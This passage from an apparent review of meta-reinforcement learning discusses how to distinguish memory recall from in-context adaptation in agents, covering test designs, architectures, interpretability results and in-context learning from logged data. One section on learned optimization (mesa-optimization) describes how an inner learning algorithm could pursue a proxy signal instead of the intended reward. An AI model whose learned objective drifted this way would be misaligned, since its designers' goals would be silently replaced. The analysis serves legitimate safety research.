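An agent that walks straight to the food may have remembered a sign or learned from its last visit. An experimenter can try to tell which happened by classifying the task the agent was trained on, or by changing something during testing and watching what the agent does.

Cherepanov and colleagues offer the most explicit classification. They borrow two terms from psychology, where declarative memory holds facts and procedural memory holds skills, such as riding a bicycle. To apply the terms to agents, they count the training environments, n_envs, and the episodes in each environment, n_eps. The memory is declarative if

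n_envs × n_eps = 1

and procedural if the product is greater than 1. Memory Decision-Making tasks test declarative memory, and meta-RL tasks test procedural memory. (The count must refer to the stretch over which the agent carries something over. Otherwise any agent trained for more than one episode would have procedural memory.)

This criterion is flawed because the count depends on how we describe the task. For example, a T-maze might have one visit per episode, with a coin toss deciding the side of the food and a sign that always shows that side. We can describe this as one maze with a random starting state, which makes n_envs 1 and the memory declarative. We can also describe it as two mazes, one with food on the left and one with food on the right, and say that the experimenter picks one at random, which makes n_envs 2 and the memory procedural. The agent receives the same observations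 and rewards with the same probabilities in both cases, so its training is the same.

In the task format of Miconi's 2023 paper, a designer can make a random quantity either a branch inside a task or a variable that changes from one task to the next. In his T-maze, the choice of sign is a branch and the appearance of the signs is a variable, but the choice of sign could also be a variable. Similarly, a bandit can be written as a single POMDP whose starting state includes the hidden payout rates.

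Whether an observation reveals the task parameter doesn't depend on this choice. The first observation in the signed maze reveals where the food is under either description. But this criterion has its own weakness, because the experimenter has to decide which inputs are observations and which are consequences of the agent's actions. For example, if the screen displays the agent's score, the image contains the reward.

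A third approach is to ask whether a single policy is optimal for every task in the distribution. Miconi calls such tasks iso-optimal and points out that they remove the need for learning to learn. To filter them out, he suggests solving a sample of tasks and testing each solution on the other tasks. If every solution does as well on each task as the one found for that task, the designer discards the set.

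This filter could wrongly accept the signed maze. The maze is iso-optimal, because following the sign is optimal wherever the food is. But a solver that is given only the version with food on the left might return "always turn left", which is also optimal there but fails when the food is on the right. A safer check is to compare the best policy that receives rewards with the best policy that doesn't. Over ten visits to the signed maze, both find food every time. In the unsigned maze, the policy that receives rewards finds food 9.5 times on average, and the other finds it 5 times.

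An experimenter who classifies a task correctly still can't be sure whether an agent trained on it adapts. As the earlier sections showed, agents trained on hidden-parameter tasks sometimes don't adapt, and a cue task with many trials might produce some that do.

### Test settings that hide a weak memory

Before asking whether an agent recalls or adapts, an experimenter should check that the test requires a memory of the right length. Cherepanov and colleagues show how this can go wrong. They define the correlation horizon ξ as the delay between an event and the decision that depends on it:

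ξ = t_r − t_e − Δt + 1,

where the event starts at step t_e and lasts Δt further steps, and the agent needs the information at step t_r. Let K be the number of steps that the agent can process at once. The task tests short-term memory if ξ ≤ K and long-term memory if ξ > K. A recurrent network takes in one step at a time, so K is 1 and nearly everything it remembers counts as long-term. A transformer with a context of 100 steps would need only short-term memory for the same corridor of 50.

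One experiment trained a transformer agent on Minigrid-Memory, where the agent sees an object in a small room, walks down a corridor, and has to turn towards a matching object at the junction. The horizon was always 22 steps in one version of the task and varied between 7 and 22 in the other. With a context of 22 steps, the agent could see the original object in either version. With a context of 14, it failed when the horizon was fixed at 22 but still had a high success rate when the horizon varied.

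The high success rate is misleading because many of the varied episodes were short enough for the smaller context. If all 16 horizons from 7 to 22 were equally common, an agent that remembered perfectly for 14 steps and guessed after that would succeed 75% of the time. An experimenter who looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that the agent had long-term memory.

Another experiment shows that which network looks better can depend on whether the test corridors are longer than the training ones. Cherepanov and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM on recorded behaviour in the passive T-maze. Both did well when the training corridors were no longer than 150 squares. At 300, the transformer scored 100% and the LSTM 87%, and at 600 and 900 the LSTM's score collapsed. But the transformer failed in any corridor longer than the ones it had trained on, while an LSTM trained on shorter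 corridors also worked in much longer ones.

These experiments are good evidence that averaging over mixed conditions can hide a failure to remember. They don't test adaptation, because the agent always sees what it needs to know.

### Memory stored outside the network

An agent can also pass a memory test by using its surroundings as a memory. The simplest way to detect this is to test a baseline agent without memory. *Explain My Surprise* (Sorokin, Buzun and colleagues, 2022) describes a task on which such an agent did surprisingly well. The task is set in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom. The agent constantly loses health in a room full of acid, where red and green objects lie around. One colour restores health and gives a reward of 1, while the other reduces health and gives −1. The colours swap roles at random between episodes, and a column in the room has the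 colour of the objects that restore health.

The agent was supposed to remember the column's colour when the column was out of sight. But in preliminary experiments, an agent without memory learned to keep the column constantly in view, even though walls blocked the view from many angles. Sorokin and colleagues therefore made the column disappear after 45 steps of an episode that could last 1,050. They also removed many of the walls to make navigation easier.

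They had to close another loophole. They did not show the agent its rewards or health, because either would have revealed which colour was good. This was right for a test of recall, but it also shows how close the task is to a hidden-parameter task. If the experimenter removed the column from the start and showed the agent its rewards, the same room would test whether the agent could learn from them. An experimenter could therefore compare the two designs using the same objects, images and movements.

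Even the revised task may not require the agent to remember the column for the whole episode. A transformer with an attention span of 100 steps reliably survived all 1,050, although the column had been gone for most of that time. The agent may have worked out which colour was good from the objects it had recently collected. Its own behaviour would then keep the information available, much as an agent in Repeat First can copy its last action. The transformer's layers could also have passed the colour forward, and the results don't distinguish these explanations.

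The T-maze has a similar loophole. Stepleton and colleagues warn that an agent in a three-dimensional corridor can keep to one side to record which way it should turn. An agent without memory could do this by moving to the left wall when it saw a "left" sign, following that wall, and turning left at the junction.

They therefore redesigned the maze so that the agent's position could not store the cue. The agent starts in a room with the cue. After 50 steps, part of the room becomes a teleporter that takes the agent to a tiny space called limbo, where it can't move or change what it sees. After 280 steps in limbo, the agent appears in the middle of a C-shaped corridor with a goal at each end. The correct goal gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one −1.

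This made the task much harder. An LSTM did well when limbo lasted 140 steps, but only the network with a chain of running averages consistently mastered 280 steps. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary corridor of the same length, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from removing the shortcut.

An agent that receives its last action as an input, as the bandit agents do, could still use a shortcut in limbo that requires a memory of only one step. It could press "left" throughout limbo. The action would have no effect on the maze, but the agent would see it on the next step and could press "left" again. An experimenter could prevent this by replacing the last-action input with a constant during limbo.

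### Changing the sign, the food and the reward signal

One maze can provide most of the tests needed to separate recall from adaptation. The design below is a proposal, not a published experiment. In each episode, the agent visits a T-maze ten times, and the food stays on the same side throughout. On the first visit, a sign points to the food with probability q. The network receives its last action and last reward, which are its only way to tell whether it found food. After training, the experimenter freezes the weights and runs episodes with one thing changed.

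The results columns of the table give, from left to right, the expected number of visits with food for three idealised agents. The first agent follows the sign on every visit and guesses if the sign is blank. The second follows the sign once, then stays with an arm after finding food there and switches after finding it empty. The third uses the same stay-or-switch rule but ignores the sign and guesses on its first visit.

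| Test episode | Recalls the sign | Uses the sign, then adapts | Ignores the sign and adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True sign | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Blank sign | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| False sign | 0 | 9 | 9.5 |
| True sign, food moves after visit 5 | 5 | 9 | 8.5 |
| True sign, reward input always 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| True sign, reward input reversed | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |

With a true sign, the total score barely distinguishes the agents. Plotting the score by visit identifies the agent that ignores the sign, because its success rate rises from 50% to 100% after the first visit. The other two agents are correct from the first visit, so their curves are flat.

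A curve can also be flat because the agent learns too quickly for the plot to show it. *METTA* (2026) reports that an agent with a neural memory had strong returns from its first episode in a task with an unknown target velocity, and stable returns in later episodes. The paper suggests that the agent quickly inferred the velocity from interaction. If so, most of the improvement happened within the first episode and would be visible only in a plot of individual steps.

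The false sign gives the clearest result, with 0 visits for recall and 9 for adaptation. It is a better test than the blank sign, because an agent trained with a perfect sign has never seen a blank one and might behave oddly just because it is unfamiliar. A false sign looks exactly like the signs from training, so the agent can detect the error only from the missing food.

A good score after the food moves is strong evidence of adaptation, but a bad score is ambiguous. An agent could learn from its first outcome and ignore the rest, which is a good policy if the food never moved during training. If it started from a true sign, it would find food on five visits, the same as an agent that only recalls. Blynel's robots reversed direction after the reward zone moved, but they had evolved in a task where the zone always moved.

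### Interfering with the reward signal

Setting the reward input to zero gives the network the same signal it receives after finding an empty arm. The adapting agents in the table therefore switch sides on every visit and find food only half the time. This drop shows that they use their reward input. A different experiment, training a new agent without that input, tests whether the task, unlike Wang and colleagues' bandits, can be solved without rewards.

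Experimenters can also scramble the reward input, for instance by replaying rewards from another episode. The values stay realistic but no longer depend on what the agent has just done. In this maze, the test could easily miss adaptation, because a successful agent's record is almost all food. An agent that received this record would stay in the arm the sign had pointed to and score 10. Reversing the signal works better. The agent finds food on its first visit but receives the signal for an empty arm, so it goes to the other arm. That arm is empty, but the agent receives the signal for food and stays for the remaining eight visits.

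None of these changes to the reward input would detect adaptation based on evidence other than reward. With the sliding puck, for example, the experimenter would have to alter the puck's apparent position as well as the reward. The design above has to hide the food from view for the same reason.

The table leaves out an agent that reads the sign once and then repeats its last turn. In every row with a true or false sign, this agent gives the same results as one that recalls the sign. To tell them apart, the experimenter can force the agent into the wrong arm on one visit. On the next visit, an agent that recalls the sign returns to the correct arm, and so does an agent that switches after finding no food. An agent that repeats its last turn keeps choosing the wrong arm for the rest of the episode.

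### Testing with unfamiliar values

Good performance on task parameters that were absent from training is evidence that the agent hasn't memorised a response to each one. Poor performance is harder to interpret, because an agent that adapts can also fail. Suppose a maze has eight arms, but the food was only ever in six of them during training. An agent that adapts well to the training tasks will search those six and may never try the other two. If it fails when the food is in one of those two, that shows only that it has learned which arms are worth searching.

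A better test changes something that doesn't affect how the agent should search. Wang and colleagues did this in their version of Harlow's task by using new photographs, since either picture could still be the rewarded one. Transfer to more distant tasks helps show how general an agent's adaptation is, but an agent can adapt without transferring that far. For example, *METTA* reports much better generalisation beyond the training task families than RL² achieves, but this doesn't mean that RL² agents fail to adapt to the tasks they were trained on.

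### What to expect when the food is unreliable

When rewards are noisy, the experimenter has to compare the agent with an ideal reasoner instead of expecting it to switch arms immediately. In one earlier maze, the correct arm contains food on 80% of visits and the other arm on 20%. When the sign is false, an agent that always follows it finds food on an average of two visits out of ten, while an ideal reasoner that expects the sign to be right 90% of the time finds food on an average of 5.8.

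The same two agents average 8.0 and 7.9 on episodes with a true sign, so an ordinary test would hardly distinguish them. They differ greatly on episodes with a false sign, though the experimenter needs to average over many episodes to see the difference.

An ideal reasoner that expects the sign to be right 99% of the time averages only 4.1 visits with food when the sign is false. It scores lower because it is right to trust a more reliable sign for longer, not because it is worse at learning from reward.

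### Training agents in the matched maze

To find out how the task affects what agents learn, the experimenter should train agents on several values of q and several numbers of visits. Everything else should stay the same, including the network, its inputs, the length of the corridor and the total number of training steps. The experimenter should then test all the agents on the same episodes.

The best policy changes abruptly at q = 1. If food is reliable and the agent gets at least two visits, an agent trained at any lower q should adapt, however rare false signs are. Training is unlikely to produce such a sharp change. In 20,000 episodes, the number Wang and colleagues used for their first bandits, an agent sees about 10,000 false signs at q = 0.5, 2,000 at q = 0.9 and 200 at q = 0.99. The experiment would show how many false signs an agent needs to see in training to learn to adapt.

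Agents trained with only one visit per episode are an important control because they never have a later visit in which to use an outcome. If agents trained on ten visits with a perfect sign ignored the missing food, and agents trained on ten visits without a useful sign responded to it, the number of visits could not explain the difference.

The experimenter should also report each training run separately. An average of 4.5 visits with food after a false sign could mean that all the agents adapt poorly, or that half adapt perfectly and score 9 while the other half only recall the sign and score 0. The second possibility is realistic, because Lange and Sprekeler's bandit networks and Yin and colleagues' image networks both varied in this way between runs.

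### Does skill at recall predict skill at adaptation?

Adapting requires some recall, because an agent has to remember an outcome until its next decision. If a network can't keep one bit for the length of a corridor, it can't use the food it found on its last visit to choose the next arm, unless something in the environment preserves that information. Poor recall over a given delay should therefore predict poor adaptation over that delay. Good recall is weaker evidence of good adaptation, since an agent can remember every outcome without using any of them.

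The structure of a network could also favour one ability over the other. The order of past experience often doesn't matter for working out which task the agent is in. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2024), in *SplAgger*, derive this for tasks whose states the agent can fully observe. The probability of task M after a history τ is

P(M | τ) ∝ P(M) · ∏_t P(a_t, r_t, s_{t+1} | s_t, M),

where s_t is the state at step t. The right-hand side is a product, and changing the order of its factors doesn't change the result. A network can therefore combine its experiences with an operation that ignores order, such as an average or a maximum.

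Averaging and taking a maximum suit different tasks. In the bandit where one arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the agent needs to weigh the evidence for each arm against the other. An average over all pulls shows which arm is ahead. A maximum over separate codes for each pull can record that the left arm has given a reward, but not whether it has done so once or five times. A maximum works better for a sign seen on the first step, because it can preserve the sign at full strength indefinitely, while the sign's share of an average falls to one thousandth after 1,000 steps.

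Beck and colleagues tested several such networks on meta-RL tasks and on two mazes designed to test long-term memory. The meta-RL tasks involved simulated walking bodies and made few demands on memory. In one of them, Walker, a GRU did about as well as the other networks. In both mazes, the GRU failed to learn the best policy within the allotted training. A network that averaged its experiences did learn it, but needed many more steps in one of the mazes.

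The paper's own network, SplAgger, feeds the output of a recurrent network into a running maximum and keeps part of that output separate. The recurrent part can count outcomes, and the maximum can then preserve the counts. SplAgger scored highest overall, though its lead on the walking tasks was small. In another comparison, a network with only the maximum beat the GRU in one of the long-memory mazes and lost to it in a task called the Planning Game. These results suggest that success on one kind of task doesn't guarantee success on the other. They are weak evidence about recall and adaptation, because the tasks also differ in their observations, actions and length, and each plot averages only three seeds.

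Tao and colleagues' POBAX collection also includes both kinds of task, such as a T-maze with a cue and a version of Battleship that shows only the last result. They trained two recurrent agents and a transformer, with 30 seeds each. Across the collection, all three did better than an agent without memory and worse than an agent with more information. This is consistent with a general memory skill, but beating an agent without memory is a low standard, because an architecture could do so on both kinds of task and still be much better at one.

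Neither study is a controlled comparison of recall and adaptation, but the matched maze would allow one. Each architecture would train once with a perfect sign and once with an uninformative one, with the same corridor lengths and with reward as an input both times. If the two abilities go together, the architectures that remember the sign over the longest corridors should also make the best use of the food they find when the sign is uninformative.

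## Does the trained network contain a learning algorithm?

Tests with false signs and altered rewards can show that an agent's choices depend on outcomes, but not how the network turns outcomes into choices. Wang and colleagues argued in 2018 that training a network by reinforcement learning on many related tasks creates a second learning algorithm inside it. Programmers write the first algorithm, which adjusts the weights. The second runs in the network's activations and keeps working when the weights are frozen. Wang and colleagues consider it a complete reinforcement learning algorithm because it explores, estimates how much reward to expect and gradually improves its choices.

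This claim drew the attention of AI safety researchers, some of whom saw the bandit agents as an early case of a network developing a learning process that nobody had designed. Others replied that standard theory predicts this behaviour. Both sides accept that the agents improve while their weights are frozen, but disagree about whether this is surprising and what it shows about how the network works internally.

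### The prefrontal-cortex theory

Wang and colleagues think the brain may contain the same two algorithms. In the standard account of how animals learn from reward, neurons that release dopamine signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. This signal changes the strength of connections between neurons, so the animal repeats actions that turned out better than expected.

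Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also keep track of recent actions, recent rewards and the values of the options. The brain therefore seems to have two systems for learning from reward. Wang and colleagues propose that one trains the other, with dopamine shaping the connections of the prefrontal cortex over many tasks so that it can learn each new task through its activity, as an LSTM does in a bandit.

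"Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system" tested its theory by training networks on tasks that neuroscientists had given to animals and people. In one task, monkeys chose between two targets whose chances of giving juice changed from time to time. Recordings showed prefrontal neurons that encoded the last choice, the last reward and the current values of the targets. The trained network, with its weights frozen, had units that encoded each of these. In the network trained on a bandit task with stable and volatile periods, about 37% of the LSTM units tracked the volatility.

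Another simulation resembles reversing the reward input in the maze. Neuroscientists had found that animals chose a lever less often if dopamine was blocked when the lever delivered food, and more often if dopamine was stimulated when the lever delivered nothing. Wang and colleagues gave a version of their network the prediction error as an input instead of the reward, and raised or lowered this input in the same way. The network's preferences shifted as the animals' had, although its weights were frozen. Dopamine in the brain might therefore affect choices by carrying information about recent rewards as well as by changing connections.

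The two-step task, which Ritter and colleagues also used, tests for more sophisticated learning. Each of its two actions leads to its usual end state 80% of the time and to the other one otherwise. Suppose the first action happens to lead to its unusual end state and the agent gets a reward there. An agent that simply repeats rewarded actions will pick the first action again, which researchers call the model-free pattern. An agent that takes the structure of the task into account will show the model-based pattern and pick the second action, because that action usually leads to the rewarded state. The trained network showed the model-based pattern, although the algorithm that trained it was model-free.

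These simulations are weak evidence about brains. Wang and colleagues trained the network on the animals' own tasks, and any learner that does well on them has to keep track of recent choices, rewards and values. They also compared only general patterns and did not fit the network to the animals' data. However, the theory can be tested. For example, it predicts that disrupting dopamine signals while an animal first learns the two-step task will interfere with the development of model-based behaviour.

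The two-step result is also less informative about the network than the name "model-based" suggests. A network could keep track of which end state has been yielding reward and store in its weights which action usually leads to each end state. It would then show the model-based pattern without simulating the consequences of its actions when it chooses.

### Why learned optimization seemed risky

Training is a form of optimization, because an algorithm searches for weights that earn more reward. In learned optimization, also called mesa-optimization, the trained network itself runs an optimization algorithm. Conjecture counts RL² agents as an example, because the outer algorithm trains weights that carry out an inner algorithm.

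The two algorithms could optimize for different goals. The outer algorithm selects weights by reward, but the inner one has to measure success using the signals that reach the network. Wang and colleagues point out that these signals need not include the reward itself, since any signal that reliably accompanies it, such as the taste of juice, would also work.

A trained network could learn from a signal other than reward. Suppose that in the maze without a sign, a feeder clicks whenever it releases food, and the network hears the click but doesn't receive the reward as an input. It learns to return to the arm where it heard the click, which earns nearly full reward in training. If someone later silences the feeder and puts a clicking device in the empty arm, the agent will find out on its first visit which arm clicks and will go there from then on. It still learns just as quickly, but it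 learns to get clicks instead of food. An agent that recalls a sign can also end up in the wrong arm, but it can't get better at reaching the clicks with practice. A more capable learner with the wrong measure of success could become very good at something its designers didn't want.

The 2018 result seemed to make this risk more concrete because the second algorithm arose under ordinary conditions. Nobody programmed it, and the network needed only a memory, reinforcement learning and a series of related tasks. If these conditions are enough, developers could create learned optimizers by accident. Conjecture argues that most training already meets these conditions, so learned optimization would be the normal result.

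Conjecture also concedes that RL² agents are not the main danger. It is more concerned about agents that have learned to search or plan, and gives three reasons to expect planning in larger RL² systems. Some trained agents already behave as if they plan. The prefrontal cortex, which may work like an RL² system, is important for human planning. Finally, the objective is structured like planning, because the agent's choice should reflect the best action in each task it might be facing, weighted by that task's probability. An agent could approximate this by imagining a few likely tasks, predicting what each action would lead to, and choosing the action that does best overall.

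The last of the three arguments doesn't establish much, because a network can get the right answer without carrying out the steps that define it. The sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 is defined by 99 additions, but multiplying 50 by 101 gives the same result. In the bandit where one arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the best choice depends only on which arm has more evidence in its favour, so the agent doesn't need to imagine possible bandits. Conjecture acknowledges that networks might learn such shortcuts instead of planning.

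### What POMDP theory already predicts

Critics of the alarmed reading argued that the result follows from basic theory, because the best policy in a POMDP generally has to depend on the history. An agent in a bandit considers the rewards each arm has given before it chooses, just as an agent playing a video game of table tennis looks at the ball before it moves. People call only the bandit case learning, perhaps because bandits are a standard problem for which researchers have designed learning algorithms. On this view, improvement with frozen weights shows only that training has found a good policy.

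The critics are right about the best policy. In the unsigned maze, an agent that ignores outcomes does much worse than the best policy, so a well-trained agent has to use them. But the theory doesn't guarantee that training will find this policy, and many of the networks described earlier never found it. Although the behavior of a good policy was predictable, it is still informative that Wang and colleagues' networks learned one.

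POMDP theory also predicts a dependence on history in the signed maze, where the best policy depends on the first observation. A dependence on history therefore isn't enough to predict that an agent will use its rewards.

A separate objection is that improvement with frozen weights reveals little about a network's internal structure, because very different mechanisms can produce the same choices. In the object-choice task, an agent can succeed by choosing the same photograph after a win and switching after a loss. A network that stores a response to each possible record of wins and losses would also make the same choices as one that works out the consequences of each action. Good performance on these tasks is therefore not evidence of search or planning.

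There is probably no sharp line between a policy that responds to its history and one that contains a learning algorithm. The stay-or-switch rule responds to history in a very simple way. Keeping a running count of the evidence looks more like learning, and adjusting the learning rate to the task's volatility looks even more like it. A network could also have learned to recognise which of several familiar tasks it faces, as in Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, or to learn tasks unlike any it was trained on. Evidence from inside a network can show which of these descriptions fits it.

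### Memory as a set of counts

Ortega and colleagues predict what the memory state of a fully trained network should contain. Suppose that a network has to predict the tosses of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After n tosses with n_H heads, the probability that the next toss is heads is

(n_H + 1) / (n + 2).

The order of the tosses doesn't matter. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads both give 3/5, so an ideal predictor can be in the same memory state after either sequence. The numbers of heads and tails are a sufficient statistic, and each toss increases one of them by one.

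An ideal predictor is therefore a machine whose states are pairs of counts. Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 LSTM cells on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The states formed a grid very similar to the grid of counts, although the researchers hadn't explicitly trained the network to count. This is striking, but it is only one plot from a very simple task. Ortega and colleagues also note that training doesn't favour the smallest possible set of states, and that networks with different random seeds can learn different sets.

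Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the prediction more thoroughly in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). They used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits for which they could calculate the best possible behaviour. Each episode lasted 20 steps. They trained ten LSTM networks on each task and compared the networks' behaviour and internal states with those of Bayes-optimal agents.

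In the prediction tasks, the two agents were compared by how much their probabilities differed. In the bandits, they were compared by total reward, because several different policies can be equally good. The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents. Networks with different starting weights varied early in training but became more alike as they approached optimal behaviour. The match with optimal behaviour was closer than in many of the experiments described earlier, probably because the tasks were short and simple.

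### Translating one agent's memory into another's

To compare the internal states, Mikulik and colleagues adapted the idea of simulation from computer science. Suppose that machines N and M receive the same inputs. M simulates N if a fixed translation φ turns each state of N into a state of M such that

φ(s_N) = s_M and output_N(x, s_N) = output_M(x, φ(s_N))

at every step, where x is the current input. In other words, someone who knew only N's state could work out M's state and would get the same output from it. If each machine simulates the other, they carry out equivalent computations.

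A neural network's states are continuous, so Mikulik and colleagues could only test for approximate simulation. They fed the same inputs to the trained network and the optimal agent and recorded their states. They then trained a separate network to translate one set of states into the other, and measured how accurate the translated states were and whether those states produced the right outputs.

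The trained networks' memory states could be translated into the optimal agents' states with very small errors, and their outputs also nearly matched. Each network's memory therefore contained what an ideal reasoner would know, and the network acted on it in nearly the same way. Translating the optimal agents' states into the networks' states was not always accurate. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks remember more than they need. For example, the optimal predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a network might be in two different states, and a fixed translation can't turn one state into two.

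Finding a value or a past reward in a network's activations is not enough to show that the network learns from reward. In the bandits, an untrained network's states could often be translated into the optimal agent's states about as accurately as a trained network's could. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large recurrent network with random weights gives almost every history its own state, so its memory contains all the information about past rewards even though the network hasn't learned to use that information. The same possibility weakens the evidence from the units that Wang and colleagues found for recent rewards, although their network behaved as if it used those rewards.

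A rough calculation shows that the trained bandit networks must have learned a way to combine outcomes, because they couldn't store a separate response to every history. With two arms, and pulls that either give a reward or don't, an agent could face about 367 billion different histories over the 20 choices in an episode. If the arms are independent, an optimal agent needs to remember only the number of wins and losses on each, and there are only 8,855 combinations of these counts. A network might therefore store something like a response to each combination, which would need no search.

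These networks therefore contain a learning algorithm in the limited sense that a rule updates a summary of the evidence after each outcome, and the summary guides their choices. The comparison doesn't show that they predict the consequences of possible actions or have a goal of their own. Mikulik and colleagues also caution that their results depend on training having reached the optimal policy, which may not happen in more complex tasks.

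### How a transformer finds a hidden reward

More complicated tasks allow more surprising mechanisms. The transformer in *From Memories to Maps* receives a record of another agent exploring a new maze, including where the reward was, and must then choose an action from a given square. In the five-by-five grid, it usually scored close to the maximum if the record contained the reward just once. When the record contained only a roundabout route to the reward, it took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random behaviour.

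The researchers looked for signs of two standard methods. A model-free agent would estimate the value of each location and move towards higher values. In the second kind of maze, a branching tree with 127 locations, they could read such values from the network's activations only within two or three steps of the reward, so the values couldn't guide it from further away. A planning agent would retrieve the locations between its current position and the goal. But the network relied mainly on memories near its current position and near the goal, and it still chose correctly when the researchers blocked its attention to the locations in between.

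In the grid, the network seems to use geometry instead. It builds a map from neighbouring moves in the record, computes the direction from its current square to the goal, and moves that way. The map was much the same when the record contained no reward, so the network seems to need the reward only to locate the goal.

In the tree, the right action is to go back towards the root, except at the six locations between the root and the reward, which require a turn into a branch. The network marks the memories on this path while it processes the record, before it has any information about where it will have to act from. When it has to choose, it checks whether its current location appears among the marked memories, and if not, it goes back towards the root.

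These results come from the best of five trained networks. They are good evidence that a network can use rewards in a new maze without a textbook reinforcement learning algorithm. An observer who saw the shortcuts might wrongly assume that the network was planning routes. The researchers trained the transformer by showing it the best action in each situation rather than by rewarding it for its own choices, so reinforcement learning might produce a different mechanism.

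### Why training might produce such an algorithm

*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) proves that training can favour weights that implement a known learning algorithm. (This is Jiuqi Wang, not Jane Wang, who led the bandit and prefrontal-cortex studies.) The paper's network predicts the value of a state rather than choosing actions. That value is the total reward expected from the state onwards, with a reward n steps away multiplied by γⁿ, where γ is less than 1.

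Temporal difference (TD) learning is a standard way to estimate such values. After moving from state s to s′ and receiving reward r, it updates its estimate V(s) by

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s)).

An earlier study found that transformers trained on many value-prediction tasks developed weights that make each layer carry out one round of temporal-difference (TD) learning on the data in the context. Each round moves the estimated value of a state towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state.

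The theorem concerns a simplified transformer that uses the same weights in every layer. Its prompt lists the reward in each state and the probabilities of moving from each state to the others. With the TD weights, layer l + 1 calculates

V_{l+1}(s) = r(s) + γ Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s) V_l(s′),

starting from V_0 = 0. Suppose that a task has a single state with a reward of 1 at every step, and that γ is 0.9. The true value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. The first layer gives 1, the second 1.9 and the third 2.71. After 30 layers, the estimate is about 9.58.

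Let J_L be the size of the average change that training would make to the weights of a network with L layers. Wang, Chandra and Zhang prove that, for the TD weights,

J_L → 0 as L → ∞.

J can't be negative, so the TD weights minimise it in the limit of infinite depth. This alone would be a modest result, since training can also converge to weights that predict poorly. The paper also proves that the predictions approach the true values as the network gets deeper. Both results hold whether training compares each prediction with the next one, as TD does, or with the total reward that followed.

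The theorem shows that training doesn't tend to move a network away from these weights once it has them, but not that training will reach them. The evidence that it does is experimental. Wang, Chandra and Zhang trained 30-layer networks on 20,000 random tasks and averaged the final weights over 20 runs. The averages matched the TD weights apart from slight noise. They matched even when training used total rewards instead of TD, so the learned algorithm wasn't a copy of the one used for training. This is the clearest case here of training producing an identifiable learning algorithm in a network's weights.

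However, it differs from the bandit agents more than it may seem to. In the theorem, the prompt states all the rewards and transition probabilities. This discloses the task parameter, so the network only has to calculate and has nothing to infer. In the tests after training, the researchers instead gave the networks ordinary sequences of states and rewards, and the predictions improved as the sequences got longer. The networks were learning from observed rewards, but not from the results of their own choices. Wang, Chandra and Zhang leave the choice of actions to future work.

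### A remembered sign and a running estimate

A remembered sign and an estimate of an arm's value are both information in a memory state, and neither needs more space by nature. Let m_t be the part of the memory state that decides which way to turn. In the signed maze, the sign sets it once, and from then on

m_{t+1} = m_t

whatever the agent finds. In the bandit where one arm pays 75% of the time and the other 25%, m_t can be the balance of evidence, and the rule is

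m_{t+1} = m_t + e_t,

where e_t is +1 for a payout on the left or a miss on the right, and −1 for the other two outcomes.

The next table applies this to episodes of ten visits or pulls. It gives a number of memory states, including the starting state, that is enough for the best policy.

| Task | Memory states | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with a reliable sign | 3 | The sign, once |
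| Maze without a sign | 3 | The first outcome, once |
| Bandit paying 75% and 25% | 19 | Every outcome |
| Bandit with two independent arms | 715 | Every outcome |

The two mazes need the same number of states, so the amount of memory required doesn't distinguish them. After the first visit, both agents can even store the same memory, "left" or "right", but one got it from a sign and the other from an outcome. The bandits are better examples of learning than the unsigned maze because outcomes keep changing the agent's state throughout the episode.

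An experimenter could look for this difference inside the agents trained on the matched mazes proposed earlier. The experimenter would give a frozen network two histories that differ only in whether it found food, and compare the resulting memory states. The states would have to differ in a way that changes the network's next choice, because even an untrained recurrent network may record every input. An agent that only recalls the sign might record that the food was missing and still return to the empty arm.

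### How much of the dispute this settles

The critics seem to be right that the bandit result needed no special explanation. A good policy for these tasks has to depend on past rewards, and theory describes quite accurately what the memory of a well-trained network contains. The result also doesn't show whether the network learned to plan, because counts and a stored response to them are enough to produce it.

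Still, the networks do something worth calling learning. In the small tasks where researchers have checked, they update a summary of the evidence much as a Bayesian reasoner would. "Conditioning on the history" and "a learning algorithm" both describe this computation. Conjecture's claim that such algorithms are nearly inevitable is harder to accept, since a reliable cue can remove the need for one and training often fails to find one.

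These experiments leave open the questions most relevant to safety. None of them tested whether a network's inner learning follows reward or some other signal that accompanied reward in training, as in the clicking feeder example. They also don't show whether larger networks trained by reinforcement learning on harder tasks would learn to search. The maze transformer managed its tasks without standard planning, but those tasks had shortcuts that made planning unnecessary. A task without such shortcuts might produce a different mechanism.

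## Does the distinction hold for agents pretrained on logged data and for language models?

Most of the agents described so far learned to adapt by acting in thousands of episodes and collecting reward. A transformer can also learn to adapt from records of other agents' behavior, without acting during training. It is trained to predict the actions in those records rather than to earn reward, so hiding the task parameter encourages learning from reward only if the recorded rewards help predict the next action.

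### Learning to learn from records

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks and saved its whole learning history, from the poor early episodes to the good later ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action in these histories from the observations, actions and rewards before it. Each training sequence covered several episodes, so the transformer had to predict the actions of an agent that was improving.

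After training, Laskin and colleagues froze the weights and let the transformer act in new tasks, with its own actions and rewards in its context. It improved from episode to episode and needed less experience than the algorithm it had imitated. Researchers usually call this effect in-context reinforcement learning.

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to predict the best action instead of the recorded one. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer receives recorded steps from a task and one situation from the same task. Whoever prepares the training data has to know the best action in that situation, but the transformer has to infer it from the recorded steps. On five-armed bandits, it explored about as well as hand-designed algorithms, although nothing in its training rewarded exploration.

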